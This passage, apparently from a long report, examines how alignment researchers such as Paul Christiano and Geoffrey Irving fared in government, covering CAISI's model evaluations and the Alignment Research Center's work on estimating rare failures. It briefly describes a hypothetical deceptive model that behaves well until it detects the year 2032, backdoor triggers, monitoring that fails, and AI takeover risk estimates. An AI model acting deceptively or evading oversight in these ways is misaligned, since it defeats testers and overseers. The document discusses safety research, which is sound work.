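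Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Politics clearly influenced the choice of subject and the publicity, and one part of the evaluation counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. But a company choosing a model would have good reason to care about a twelvefold difference in hijacking, whoever published it. The centre then evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as the most capable from China at the time of its release.

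The centre's methods continued to improve. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some were private, so developers could not train for them. The results showed why governments wanted their own tests. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on the centre's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

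To combine results from many benchmarks, the centre borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ, and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of success is one half, and this approaches one as ability increases. The centre finds the scores that best fit all the results at once, then puts them on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of success on any task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports scores of 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4 Pro, which means GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. The method assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability,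 which is a simplification, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

### The centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose another alignment researcher, Collin Burns, as the centre's director. Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk, also citing the Post, reported that he was removed because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of NIST took over as acting head. News had emerged in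 June of an order to stop publishing evaluations. The centre released one more in July, a joint assessment with the UK institute of Moonshot's Kimi K3, but by November it had stopped publishing its research. It still had no permanent leader, and its budget was $10 million a year, according to ABC News.

The order followed a change in who tests models. On 2 June, President Trump had told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought this duplicated the centre's work, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gizmodo, which added that the centre would probably continue its own tests internally. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the administration to let the centre publish again where possible. He argued that its findings helped American businesses avoid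 insecure Chinese models and helped other researchers in their own work (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

Two former officials told the Associated Press that some of the centre's officials now also report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. The tests that Christiano helped to establish may still inform government decisions, but outsiders can no longer judge how good the tests are.

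### How much was Christiano's doing

Christiano probably played an important part in the institute's testing. The department gave him that job, and he describes himself as the former technical lead of both the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation also says he worked there on evaluating frontier models and reducing the risks. At ARC he had set up such a programme from almost nothing, which few people in government had done.

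It is much harder to say which decisions were Christiano's. The title page of the o1 report names only the two institutes, and the cover of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) credits the institute as a whole. The tests needed engineers to build the software and specialists from several agencies to interpret the results. The UK institute designed and ran its own part of the joint tests, so its results are not his work.

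Christiano's part in the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to judge. Both companies knew his work, and he had led alignment research at OpenAI, so his presence may have reassured them that the testers would be competent. But the companies had already promised the Biden administration to share details of their models, and they were also working with the UK institute. Kelly, as director, spoke for the US institute when it announced the agreements. The companies might well have signed without Christiano, though perhaps later or on less useful terms.

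The White House prompted the centre's later evaluations of Chinese models. Christiano may have influenced how the centre measured them, and its insistence on private benchmarks and on choosing tests in advance is what one would hope for from an experienced technical lead. But he moved to a part-time role in 2026, and it is unclear when, so he may have had little to do with the V4 Pro evaluation that spring.

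His most plausible contribution was helping the institute produce competent tests sooner. It had a small staff and up to $10 million to set up the whole organisation, yet it published a serious examination of an unreleased model about eight months after he arrived. Another technical lead could probably have achieved this eventually, but the institute might not have had the time, because its political support changed completely a month after the o1 results appeared.

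### Conflicts of interest and the OpenAI board

According to Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, Christiano declined to serve on METR's board or as its adviser because of his government role. This brief, automatically generated record is the only available account, so the details are uncertain. US law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that would financially affect an organisation they help to run. METR tests models from the same companies as the institute, and might want to work with the institute or receive funding from it.

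If the record is right, METR lost the formal guidance of Christiano, who had started it, just as governments and companies were beginning to rely on outside evaluators. The loss was probably modest, because Barnes already led the organisation and it had its own staff. Christiano had also given up running ARC, where his absence could do more damage.

By August 2026, Christiano had returned to ARC as executive director to pursue its research on explaining how neural networks work. He still worked at the centre one day a week as a special government employee, a category for temporary and part-time federal staff, so he could advise the government without giving up his research again. Krueger, Gal and Bengio had shown that part-time arrangements were possible in Britain, but an adviser who comes in one day a week can't lead a testing team as Christiano did in 2024.

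When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, he also became a member of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI, including the company that develops its models. According to the foundation's announcement, he is a full member of its board but a non-voting observer on the company's. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported less specifically that he was joining both boards.

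The committee could give him more direct influence over one developer than he had in government, because it is part of the body that controls OpenAI, while the institute had no authority over companies' releases. But he is one of several members, and the foundation chose him. It welcomed him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. It is too early to tell how much difference he will make when a decision would cost the company money.

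The board seat also made Christiano less useful to the government, because he has to stay out of evaluations of every company's models, not only OpenAI's. The wider restriction makes sense, since a harsh evaluation of a competitor could benefit OpenAI. The centre can still ask him about ways to reduce risks, but he can no longer evaluate models, which is the work it hired him to do.

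## The Alignment Research Center without its founder

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the small theory group Christiano founded, continued its work while he tested models for the US government. It had about three permanent theorists and one line of research when he left. ARC is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what alignment research loses when a leader goes into government. It is an imperfect one because it involves only one organisation, AI tools for mathematics improved enormously over the same period, and Christiano kept some ties to ARC.

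### A very small organisation

Christiano announced ARC on 27 April 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. At the end of that year, its only research staff were Christiano and Mark Xu, and it hoped to hire one or two more people, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!* It was looking for alignment methods that would keep working however large AI systems became and however they worked internally.

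By the summer of 2023, Christiano led a theory team with two other permanent members, Xu and Jacob Hilton, and up to three temporary ones. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, each researcher usually worked on a problem alone and met an adviser about twice a week. The team also spent a lot of time discussing which problems deserved attention, so choosing the direction was never entirely Christiano's job.

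ARC paused hiring in January 2024, three months before the government announced his appointment, and expected to resume later that year. It may have paused because he was leaving, but it gave no reason.

Jacob Hilton, a mathematician who had worked at OpenAI, was ARC's executive director by December 2025, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Benjamin Hilton, who was head of alignment at the UK institute, is a different person. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist who visited for two weeks that winter described ARC as much like a university computer science lab, with regular meetings to help people who were stuck and a lot of arguing at the whiteboard. The physicist wrote that new researchers typically came for ten weeks and stayed if both sides were happy.

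The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists its current research staff as Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. ARC therefore has four permanent theorists besides its founder, up from two in 2023. Xu is no longer listed, nor are Eric Neyman and George Robinson, who both contributed to the group's main results while Christiano was away.

Christiano announced his return in August 2026, but he had probably taken over a little earlier. In June, MATS still described him as having previously run ARC, but by July his own website listed him as its executive director. He had been gone for a little over two years.

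### Explanations for a computer to read

The first big problem ARC worked on was "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict what its security cameras will show. A burglar tampers with a camera, and the model correctly predicts normal footage, even though it has inferred that the burglar is inside. More training on footage won't help, because the prediction was right. ARC wanted a training method that would reward the model for reporting the burglar.

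ARC thought this would require knowing why a network gave a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by identifying parts of a network that people can understand. ARC doubts that people will ever understand a large network completely, because a full explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to read. ARC therefore wants to write the explanation in a formal language and design an algorithm that uses it to answer questions about the network.

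Computers can check mathematical proofs, but a proof has to be certain, which is probably too much to ask for the behaviour of a large neural network. ARC instead wanted what it called heuristic arguments, which a computer could check but new information could overturn. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. The basic rule is to assume that two things are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

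For example, suppose a circuit has three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if the first and second inputs are both 1 and the second and third are both 1. All three inputs must then be 1, which has a probability of 1/8. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of both inputs being 1, so an estimate that treated the pairs as independent would be 1/16. An algorithm could correct this estimate after learning that the pairs share the second input.

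ARC's researchers believe that there is a reason for any surprising pattern in a computation, and that a reasonably short explanation could describe it. They call this the no-coincidence principle. It applies, for example, when a network behaves in a way that a simple estimate would not predict.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) first hoped to use explanations as an alarm. For example, a bank's security cameras normally show a quiet bank because nobody has broken in. A computer that had this explanation might detect when the footage looked quiet for some other reason. The idea is still attractive, but Winer admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that he couldn't begin to say how it would work, and that nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture. By late 2024, ARC was working on the narrower and more easily tested question of how often a network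 will do something very rare.

### Failures too rare to see

The obvious way to measure how often a model fails is to run it many times and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the number of runs is *N*, the typical error of this estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Suppose a model fails once in a million runs. A tester who runs it a million times will see one failure on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none, and the typical error is as large as the failure rate. Reducing the error to a tenth of the failure rate takes 100 million runs. Even being 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

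That would be practical for a simple program. For an advanced AI system, however, a panel of other AI systems might have to investigate each answer to decide whether it was harmful. A failure rate of one in a million would also mean a thousand failures a day for a model that answered a billion questions a day.

A rare failure can also become common when circumstances change. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary test questions might almost never lead the model to conclude that it is 2032, but in that year nearly every question would.

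In a simple enough case, anyone can make a mechanistic estimate by hand from the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, without running the network. For example, a network might multiply one random input by 3 and another by 4, add the results, and fail if the total exceeds 23.8. The inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The total then follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The network fails when the total is more than 4.76 standard deviations above average, which happens about once in a million runs.

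Real networks are much harder because they have many layers. After the first layer, the numbers no longer follow a neat bell curve, and they depend on one another in complicated ways.

Neyman gives a larger example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose an analysis of a model shows that a catastrophe requires three separate conditions, each with a one in a million chance. If the conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, or more than 30,000 years at a million runs a second. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million runs.

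The estimate is correct only if the three conditions are independent. If a single trigger causes all three, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation of the model would have to reveal such a trigger, just as the explanation of the circuit revealed the shared input.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC reorganised its research around beating random sampling. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has a fairly short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling would, with about the same computation.

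The full version concerns a network with weights θ that takes two inputs, a context *c* and a random input *x*. Its output is M(c, x). The algorithm, G, receives the weights, the context, an explanation π and a number ε that sets how accurate it has to be. For every type of network, there should be a single algorithm that works whatever the weights are. For every set of weights, there should be an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights themselves. With that explanation, the algorithm must meet three conditions for every value of ε:

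1. It takes no more than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. On average over random contexts, its squared error is no larger than the error from sampling 1/ε² times: E_c[(G − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
3. It is "mechanistic", which means that it works out its answer from the structure of the network.

E stands for an average and Var for the variance, which measures how much the output varies. If ε is 0.01, the algorithm has to do as well as 10,000 runs of the network.

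The contexts are there to prevent cheating. Without them, the explanation could contain the network's average output, and the algorithm could copy it. An explanation can't list the answers for a vast number of contexts, so it has to describe something more general about how the network works.

The third condition is the weakest part of the statement, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, the algorithm must never extrapolate from inputs it has checked to inputs it hasn't. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output. The algorithm then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic algorithm changes its estimate only for those 100 inputs, so its answer is 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0. It changes its estimate for the other inputs only when there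 is an explanation for why they would also produce 1.

This would be perverse for most purposes, but it makes more sense for a model that might be deceiving its testers, because its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

Nobody can prove the principle until someone defines that word. The principle also has some bold implications, such as that a computer could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strengths, without having them play. But researchers can test it clearly by choosing a type of network, designing an algorithm and seeing whether the algorithm beats sampling.

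ARC aims only to match sampling on networks in general, because some features of a network are due to chance and can be learned only by checking. It expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit, but this is a hope that the principle doesn't guarantee.

An explanation would also be useless if nobody could find it. ARC therefore has a more practical version, in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, taking about as long as the training does. This would roughly double the cost of training, which Neyman considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. Tracking the training may be essential, because a finished network could in principle be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does.

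### What ARC produced before and after he left

| | April 2021 to April 2024 | April 2024 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Christiano | Jacob Hilton, by December 2025 |
| Permanent theorists | Two at the end of 2021, three in 2023 | Four still there besides Christiano |
| Hiring | Rounds in early 2022 and 2023, then a pause from January 2024 | Mostly ten-week visits that could lead to a permanent job |
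| Main theoretical work | Eliciting latent knowledge, heuristic arguments, detecting anomalies | Rare failures, backdoors, the matching sampling principle, random networks |
| Other projects | Model evaluations (now METR), prizes for ideas on latent knowledge | A public contest to improve ARC's algorithms |

In the first months after Christiano left, ARC worked on several problems. Xu wrote about estimating the risk of very rare failures. Gabriel Wu, a former intern, described experiments, done with Jacob Hilton, that compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models with one to four layers. ARC also released a paper on backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. In late 2024, Hilton posted *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, which tried to connect this work.

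On 18 November 2025, Neyman wrote that ARC was making theoretical progress "at the fastest pace that I've seen since I first interned in 2022". He gave most of the credit to ARC's new goal of outperforming sampling. Before adopting that goal, ARC had no particular standard for deciding whether its methods were good enough.

His remark is important because it ranks 2025 above almost two years when Christiano was in charge. But it is an employee's opinion, from a post inviting job applications, and most of the results the post described were unpublished. One was an algorithm for estimating how often a simple single-layer network outputs only zeros. ARC had extended the same approach to other problems, including estimating how often random logical formulas come out true. Neyman also reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which had been trained.

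The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published four more blog posts about its research between that post and Winer's overview in mid-2026. Counting posts isn't a good way to compare the two periods, though, because under Christiano ARC also started the evaluation project that became METR, which has probably influenced AI companies more than all of ARC's theory so far.

### Beating sampling on random networks

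The main result came in May 2026, in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The task was to estimate a neural network's average output on random inputs. The networks were multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. Their weights were random, as they are before training.

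Their algorithm never runs the network on any input. It keeps a summary of how the numbers in each layer are distributed and updates that summary from one layer to the next:

1. The inputs follow independent bell curves, so the algorithm starts with an exact description of them.
2. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights and adds them up. The algorithm calculates how this changes the averages, the variation of each number and the extent to which numbers vary together. It can also track more complicated quantities that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. All of these quantities are called cumulants.
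3. The network then replaces every negative number with zero. The algorithm approximates this step with a polynomial and updates the cumulants again.
4. After the last layer, it reads off the average output.

Tracking more kinds of cumulant takes longer but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide, with many units in each layer. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions. For the more common function that sets negative numbers to zero, they relied on experiments.

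In those experiments, the layers were up to 256 units wide. With two hidden layers, the best algorithms were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four they were about 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, they started to do worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. Modern AI systems have many more layers, so depth is a serious limitation.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the networks so that the output was the probability of a rare event. They gave their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero once an event is rarer than about one in 5,700. The new algorithm had a typical error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000. It was more accurate than every other method they tried until the events were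 nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,700.

A developer could in principle use such estimates during training. Ordinary training adjusts a model according to what it does on its training examples, so a disaster that never occurs in those examples has no effect on the model. If an algorithm could calculate the chance of the disaster from the weights, training could reduce that chance without the disaster ever happening. Wu and colleagues tried a version of this by training one small network to imitate another. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

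That is probably because the algorithm relies on the weights being random, and training makes them less random. In a trained network, a few complicated relationships can become very important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Jacob Hilton compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so ARC has dealt with the starting point. It still needs a way to update the estimate after each step of training, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

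Christiano and Hilton were joint senior authors of this paper, and Christiano gave his ARC address on it while he still had a government post. The UK institute's Alignment Project also funded the work, and Irving commented on a draft. Christiano therefore contributed to some of what ARC achieved in his absence, with help from the institute that Irving had joined.

ARC then launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on the algorithm, and promised at least $100,000 in prizes after a warm-up round, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average output, within a limit on computation. The most accurate program wins. The contest is a cheap way for a group of about five people to get help, and ARC could hold it only because it now had a problem whose solutions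 could be scored.

### An insider's doubts

David Matolcsi, a former ARC theorist, thinks ARC's whole approach is probably mistaken. He explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 series of posts that ARC publicised on its own blog.

One of Matolcsi's objections concerns ARC's aim of explaining a network. ARC accepts that some of what a network does is chance, or a fact about the world learned from its data, and that an explanation need not account for either. Matolcsi thought ARC had no clear way to distinguish these from behaviour that does need an explanation, which made it hard to say what ARC's goal was.

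The matching sampling principle partly meets this objection, because under it an explanation is good enough if it lets an algorithm do as well as sampling, whatever it leaves out. Winer writes that the progress of the past 15 months or so came after Matolcsi's posts, and that the posts don't reflect much of what ARC now considers central. But he also writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find the structure in a network and put it into a useful form, and he calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag".

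Real data are another difficulty. ARC's algorithms work on inputs with a known mathematical distribution, but nobody has a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC has spent very little time on this problem. It has also done little recent work on what to align a system to. Even a perfect estimate of how often a model causes a catastrophe requires a definition of catastrophe, and Winer considers this the most neglected part of the agenda.

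Matolcsi spent 15 months at ARC and concluded that either its research was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of the basics. Either way, he thought, his time there had not been productive. If he wrote the posts soon after leaving, most of those months came after Christiano had left. Christiano was the agenda's main architect, and as a mentor he might have answered Matolcsi's objections, or at least persuaded him sooner that they had no answer. But ARC's theory was also at its vaguest then, and a new researcher might have been just as frustrated if Christiano had stayed.

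### Why Christiano came back

Christiano explained his decision in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He thinks there is a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI systems become broadly superhuman. He uses "break down" to mean that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over.

He divides most current alignment research into three kinds and worries that they could all fail together. Some researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations. Their work might not help if every sufficiently capable model learns to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the training. Others try to monitor models and block harmful actions, but this will stop working when people can't recognise a harmful action even after someone points it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment,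 but that alone doesn't correct it.

If existing methods break down, Christiano expects governments and companies could delay dangerous systems by months or years, but probably not decades. He doubts that people busy with emergencies could invent a new approach from scratch in that time, even with help from AI, so he would like to have one ready. ARC's approach seems to him the most promising single backup plan.

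The plan relies on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, even when the program is a network with trillions of weights. Christiano considers this very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results in the end. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than creating the behaviour. If training can find the behaviour, a similar process might find the explanation. He gives this second bet less than a 50% chance.

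He puts ARC's overall chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. Counting smaller benefits too, he estimates that a few years of ARC's work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. That is about a one in 250 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which he considers much better than most of his alternatives.

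These numbers are one person's judgement, and the result depends heavily on them. If ARC's chance of success were 1% rather than 10%, its main benefit would be a tenth as large. Christiano was also recruiting when he wrote the post, and people who have spent years on an idea tend to overrate it. But 10% is a modest claim for a recruiter, and he pointed out a good reason to work elsewhere. He thinks existing methods could probably cope in principle, but that an AI takeover might still happen because companies apply them badly. Someone who agrees with him might do more good by helping companies apply them well.

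One reader thought Christiano was too optimistic about existing methods. The reader believed that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary training adjusted by hand, and that none of the techniques in use has much chance of working on far more capable systems. If so, the world needs a backup plan more than Christiano suggests, though not necessarily this one.

ARC is still a long way from its goal. It has a collection of very small trained networks called AlgZoo, and Christiano wrote that explaining them would be a huge milestone. He also said that ARC couldn't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

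Christiano planned to concentrate on ARC's research for six months and said that he might do more government work later. He didn't describe leaving ARC as a mistake, and the matching sampling principle, which attracted him back in 2026, didn't exist when he left in April 2024. He thinks that if the current approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months, a prediction he could hardly have made about its earlier, vaguer aims.

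### How much his absence cost ARC

ARC clearly did well without its founder in one respect. Its most important change of direction came about a year after he left, and he is not among the six people whom Wu and colleagues credit with proposing the matching sampling principle. He may have influenced it in conversation, but in the three years he led ARC, it did not develop a comparable standard for measuring its progress.

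The people who made the change were nevertheless building on Christiano's work. The random-network algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. Neyman and Hilton had also joined ARC while he was running it. On this view, ARC spent two years relying on ideas and staff from his time there, and the main harm from his absence would have appeared only when it needed new ones.

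The paper helps show how much the later work added. When Wu and colleagues removed two of their refinements, the algorithm's error no longer shrank as the networks got wider, and it performed worse than sampling. Hilton writes that ARC found details like these only because it had started trying to beat sampling. The 2022 idea was necessary, but other people turned it into a result. Christiano shared credit for the final paper, though nobody outside ARC knows which refinements were his.

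It is harder to judge whether ARC would have gone faster with him. He might have seen the value of competing with sampling a year earlier. He might also have kept the group on the broader questions he had chosen in 2021, and colleagues sometimes find it easier to change the plan after a founder leaves.

The stronger argument that Christiano's absence hurt ARC is that the group stayed small. Winer describes the search for new estimation algorithms as easy to divide among many researchers, including academics who have never worked on alignment. Yet ARC gained only a few permanent theorists in two years, and several parts of its agenda had almost nobody working on them. Christiano's reputation would probably have attracted more applicants and more money. When he returned, he expected ARC to grow rapidly and advertised for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research. By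 November 2026, ARC was offering visiting positions year-round. It now has to compete for theorists with Resolution, which has far more money.

How much it matters what ARC missed depends on whether its approach works. If Matolcsi is right, a larger ARC would mostly have put more talented people on a dead end, and Christiano's two years in government set alignment research back very little. If the approach works but comes too late for the systems that need it, those two years could matter a great deal. By Christiano's timetable, it could be apparent by the summer of 2027 if the approach has failed.

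## What the cases have in common and where they differ

ARC and the debate researchers at Google DeepMind kept producing research after their leaders left for government, and so did the academics who served part-time. The cases therefore differ least in research output, and more in who trained newcomers, who led the research afterwards and what the governments gained.

| Researcher | Research output | Mentorship | Agenda leadership | Effect on government |
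|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | Kept publishing, on safety cases and debate | Gave up his DeepMind team but advised most of the UK institute's teams | DeepMind continued its debate work; several members of his government team left with him | Started the safety case programme and helped word the Seoul commitments |
| Christiano | Shared credit for ARC's main result; the US institute's reports didn't name him | ARC gained only a few permanent theorists | Colleagues chose ARC's new goal | Was technical lead when the US institute tested o1 |
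| Krueger | Kept publishing | Kept supervising students for almost two years afterwards | Kept his research going, then turned to campaigning | Helped plan the Taskforce's first research |
| Dalrymple | Open-source tools, still in development | Funded other people's teams | Led his own agenda with £59 million | Directed public money to mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Gal | Kept publishing | Kept taking PhD students | Kept his group, which works mostly outside alignment | Founded the Safeguards team |
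| Summerfield | Mostly outside alignment | Mostly outside alignment | Mostly outside alignment | Took charge of research on societal impacts |
| Bengio | Kept his university post | Kept his university post | Gained a say in ARIA's programme | Chaired the *International AI Safety Report* |

A group can evidently manage for two years without its leader, as ARC did, if other members can choose good problems. The UK institute's alignment team was more fragile, since its members could follow Irving to an organisation with far more money. Dalrymple's programme changed hands more smoothly because Ammann already knew the work. Having a successor ready probably matters more than whether the leader goes to a government, a company or a nonprofit.

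Irving could also do things in government that would be unusual for the head of a company team. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, about a three-day meeting in London that October. He wanted to bring in specialists in complexity theory, software verification and the mathematics of learning.

Researchers may not have needed to serve full-time to make a lasting contribution. Gal founded the Safeguards team while keeping his Oxford post. This arrangement was open mainly to academics, though, and Irving could hardly have worked for a government institute while employed by DeepMind.

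### How many researcher-years went to government

A tally of the time senior researchers gave to government can start in September 2023, when the Taskforce announced its first advisers, and run to the end of November 2026.

Irving served full-time from April 2024 until about June 2026, or 2.2 years. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he spent the four months between DeepMind and the institute travelling with his family, spending time in London and doing some mathematics. The field also lost his work during those months, but they don't count as government service. Christiano served for about 2.2 years before returning to ARC, and has since worked for the government one day a week, which brings his total to 2.3 years. If Krueger worked half-time for six months, he adds a quarter of a year, for a combined total of about 4.8 researcher-years.

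Dalrymple adds another 2.8 years. The other three academics' hours aren't public, so any figure for them is a guess. If Gal and Summerfield each worked half-time, and Bengio worked one day a week until the end of 2025, the three add about 2.6 years, for a total of 10.2. If each worked one day a week, the total would be about 9. If all three had worked full-time, it would be about 14.

According to the best recent count, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. The count covers the staff of about 70 organisations, based on their websites, LinkedIn pages and published work. It can easily miss people at AI companies who spend only part of their time on safety, so the true number may be considerably higher. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, reports no reliable figure for 2026. If the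 field grew by 21% a year, as the count suggests, its total work over the same 39 months was about 1,900 researcher-years.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who could lead a research team. The number of MATS mentors is a rough substitute, and it was 100 in the summer of 2026, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Some of those mentors don't lead teams, and some work on other subjects, such as biosecurity, while many research leads don't mentor for MATS. But 100 is plausible for a field with about 70 organisations, some with several teams. A hundred leads would have worked a combined 325 years in that time.

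| Who counts as senior | Researcher-years | Share of all technical safety work | Share of 100 leads' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had led an alignment team: Irving, Christiano and Krueger | 4.8 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| The same three and Dalrymple, who had his own alignment agenda | 7.6 | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| All seven | 10.2 | 0.5% | 3.1% |

Adding four more people only doubles the total. The size of the loss depends much more on how many others could have done what these researchers did. If only 20 people in the world had started a line of alignment research that others now work on, the same 4.8 years would be about 7% of their time, and a tenth of them would have been in government for most of the period. The loss will seem trivial to someone who thinks alignment researchers are largely interchangeable, but not to someone who thinks a few founders determine what the field discovers.

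No one seems to have counted the comparable researchers who joined AI companies in the same years, so it is impossible to say what share of those who moved chose government.

These figures also overstate how much alignment research was lost. Dalrymple spent his whole term on his own agenda, and Irving led an alignment team for at least his last year in government. Christiano came much closer to stopping alignment research entirely, though he still contributed to ARC's main paper.

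### Who trained the next researchers

The individual cases contain little information about mentorship. MATS has the best records because it has published lists of mentors since 2022, when it was a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI).

Neither Irving nor Christiano appears in the early lists of MATS mentors. SERI MATS's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) named six mentors for that summer, including Beth Barnes, who was running ARC's evaluation project. SERI MATS (2022) named 17 for the following winter, and SERI MATS (2023) named 15 for the summer after that. Those lists may have been incomplete, but MATS (2023) gave a final selection for the winter of 2023–24, which included Dalrymple, who had by then started at ARIA, but not Irving or Christiano. MATS therefore probably didn't lose a mentor when Irving and Christiano entered government, though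 DeepMind and ARC each lost a researcher.

The UK institute soon became a source of mentors itself. MATS listed it among the organisations supplying mentors for winter 2024–25 (MATS 2024) and summer 2025 (MATS 2025). Six members of its red team later offered to supervise MATS trainees, known as fellows. Each fellow would meet a mentor for an hour a week, and Irving and Gal would occasionally comment on the projects, according to MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*. The fellows could also use frontier models before their release, which few mentors outside the AI companies could have arranged. The institute was again among the hosts in summer 2026.

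Irving therefore did some mentoring through MATS while in government, as an occasional adviser. Christiano's record is less clear. In June 2026 MATS already had a mentor page for him that listed the US centre as his employer, so he may have started, or agreed to start, before he returned to ARC. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* now lists him as one of five mentors in ARC's own group, apparently for this autumn's programme.

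If both men had become MATS mentors instead of working in government, they might have supervised about 14 people across the four programmes that began after April 2024 and before the summer of 2026. This rough estimate uses the ratio from the summer 2025 programme, which had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, or 1.7 fellows per mentor, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. By MATS's count, around 80% of earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. At that rate, the two mentors would have added about 11 new researchers.

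Even that small number is right only if nobody else would have supervised them, and many people wanted to. MATS received 115 mentor applications in summer 2025. For the previous winter, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to accept only 80. If Irving or Christiano had taken some of those fellows, the fellows might have learned more, but other mentors would have had fewer and the total would not have been much higher.

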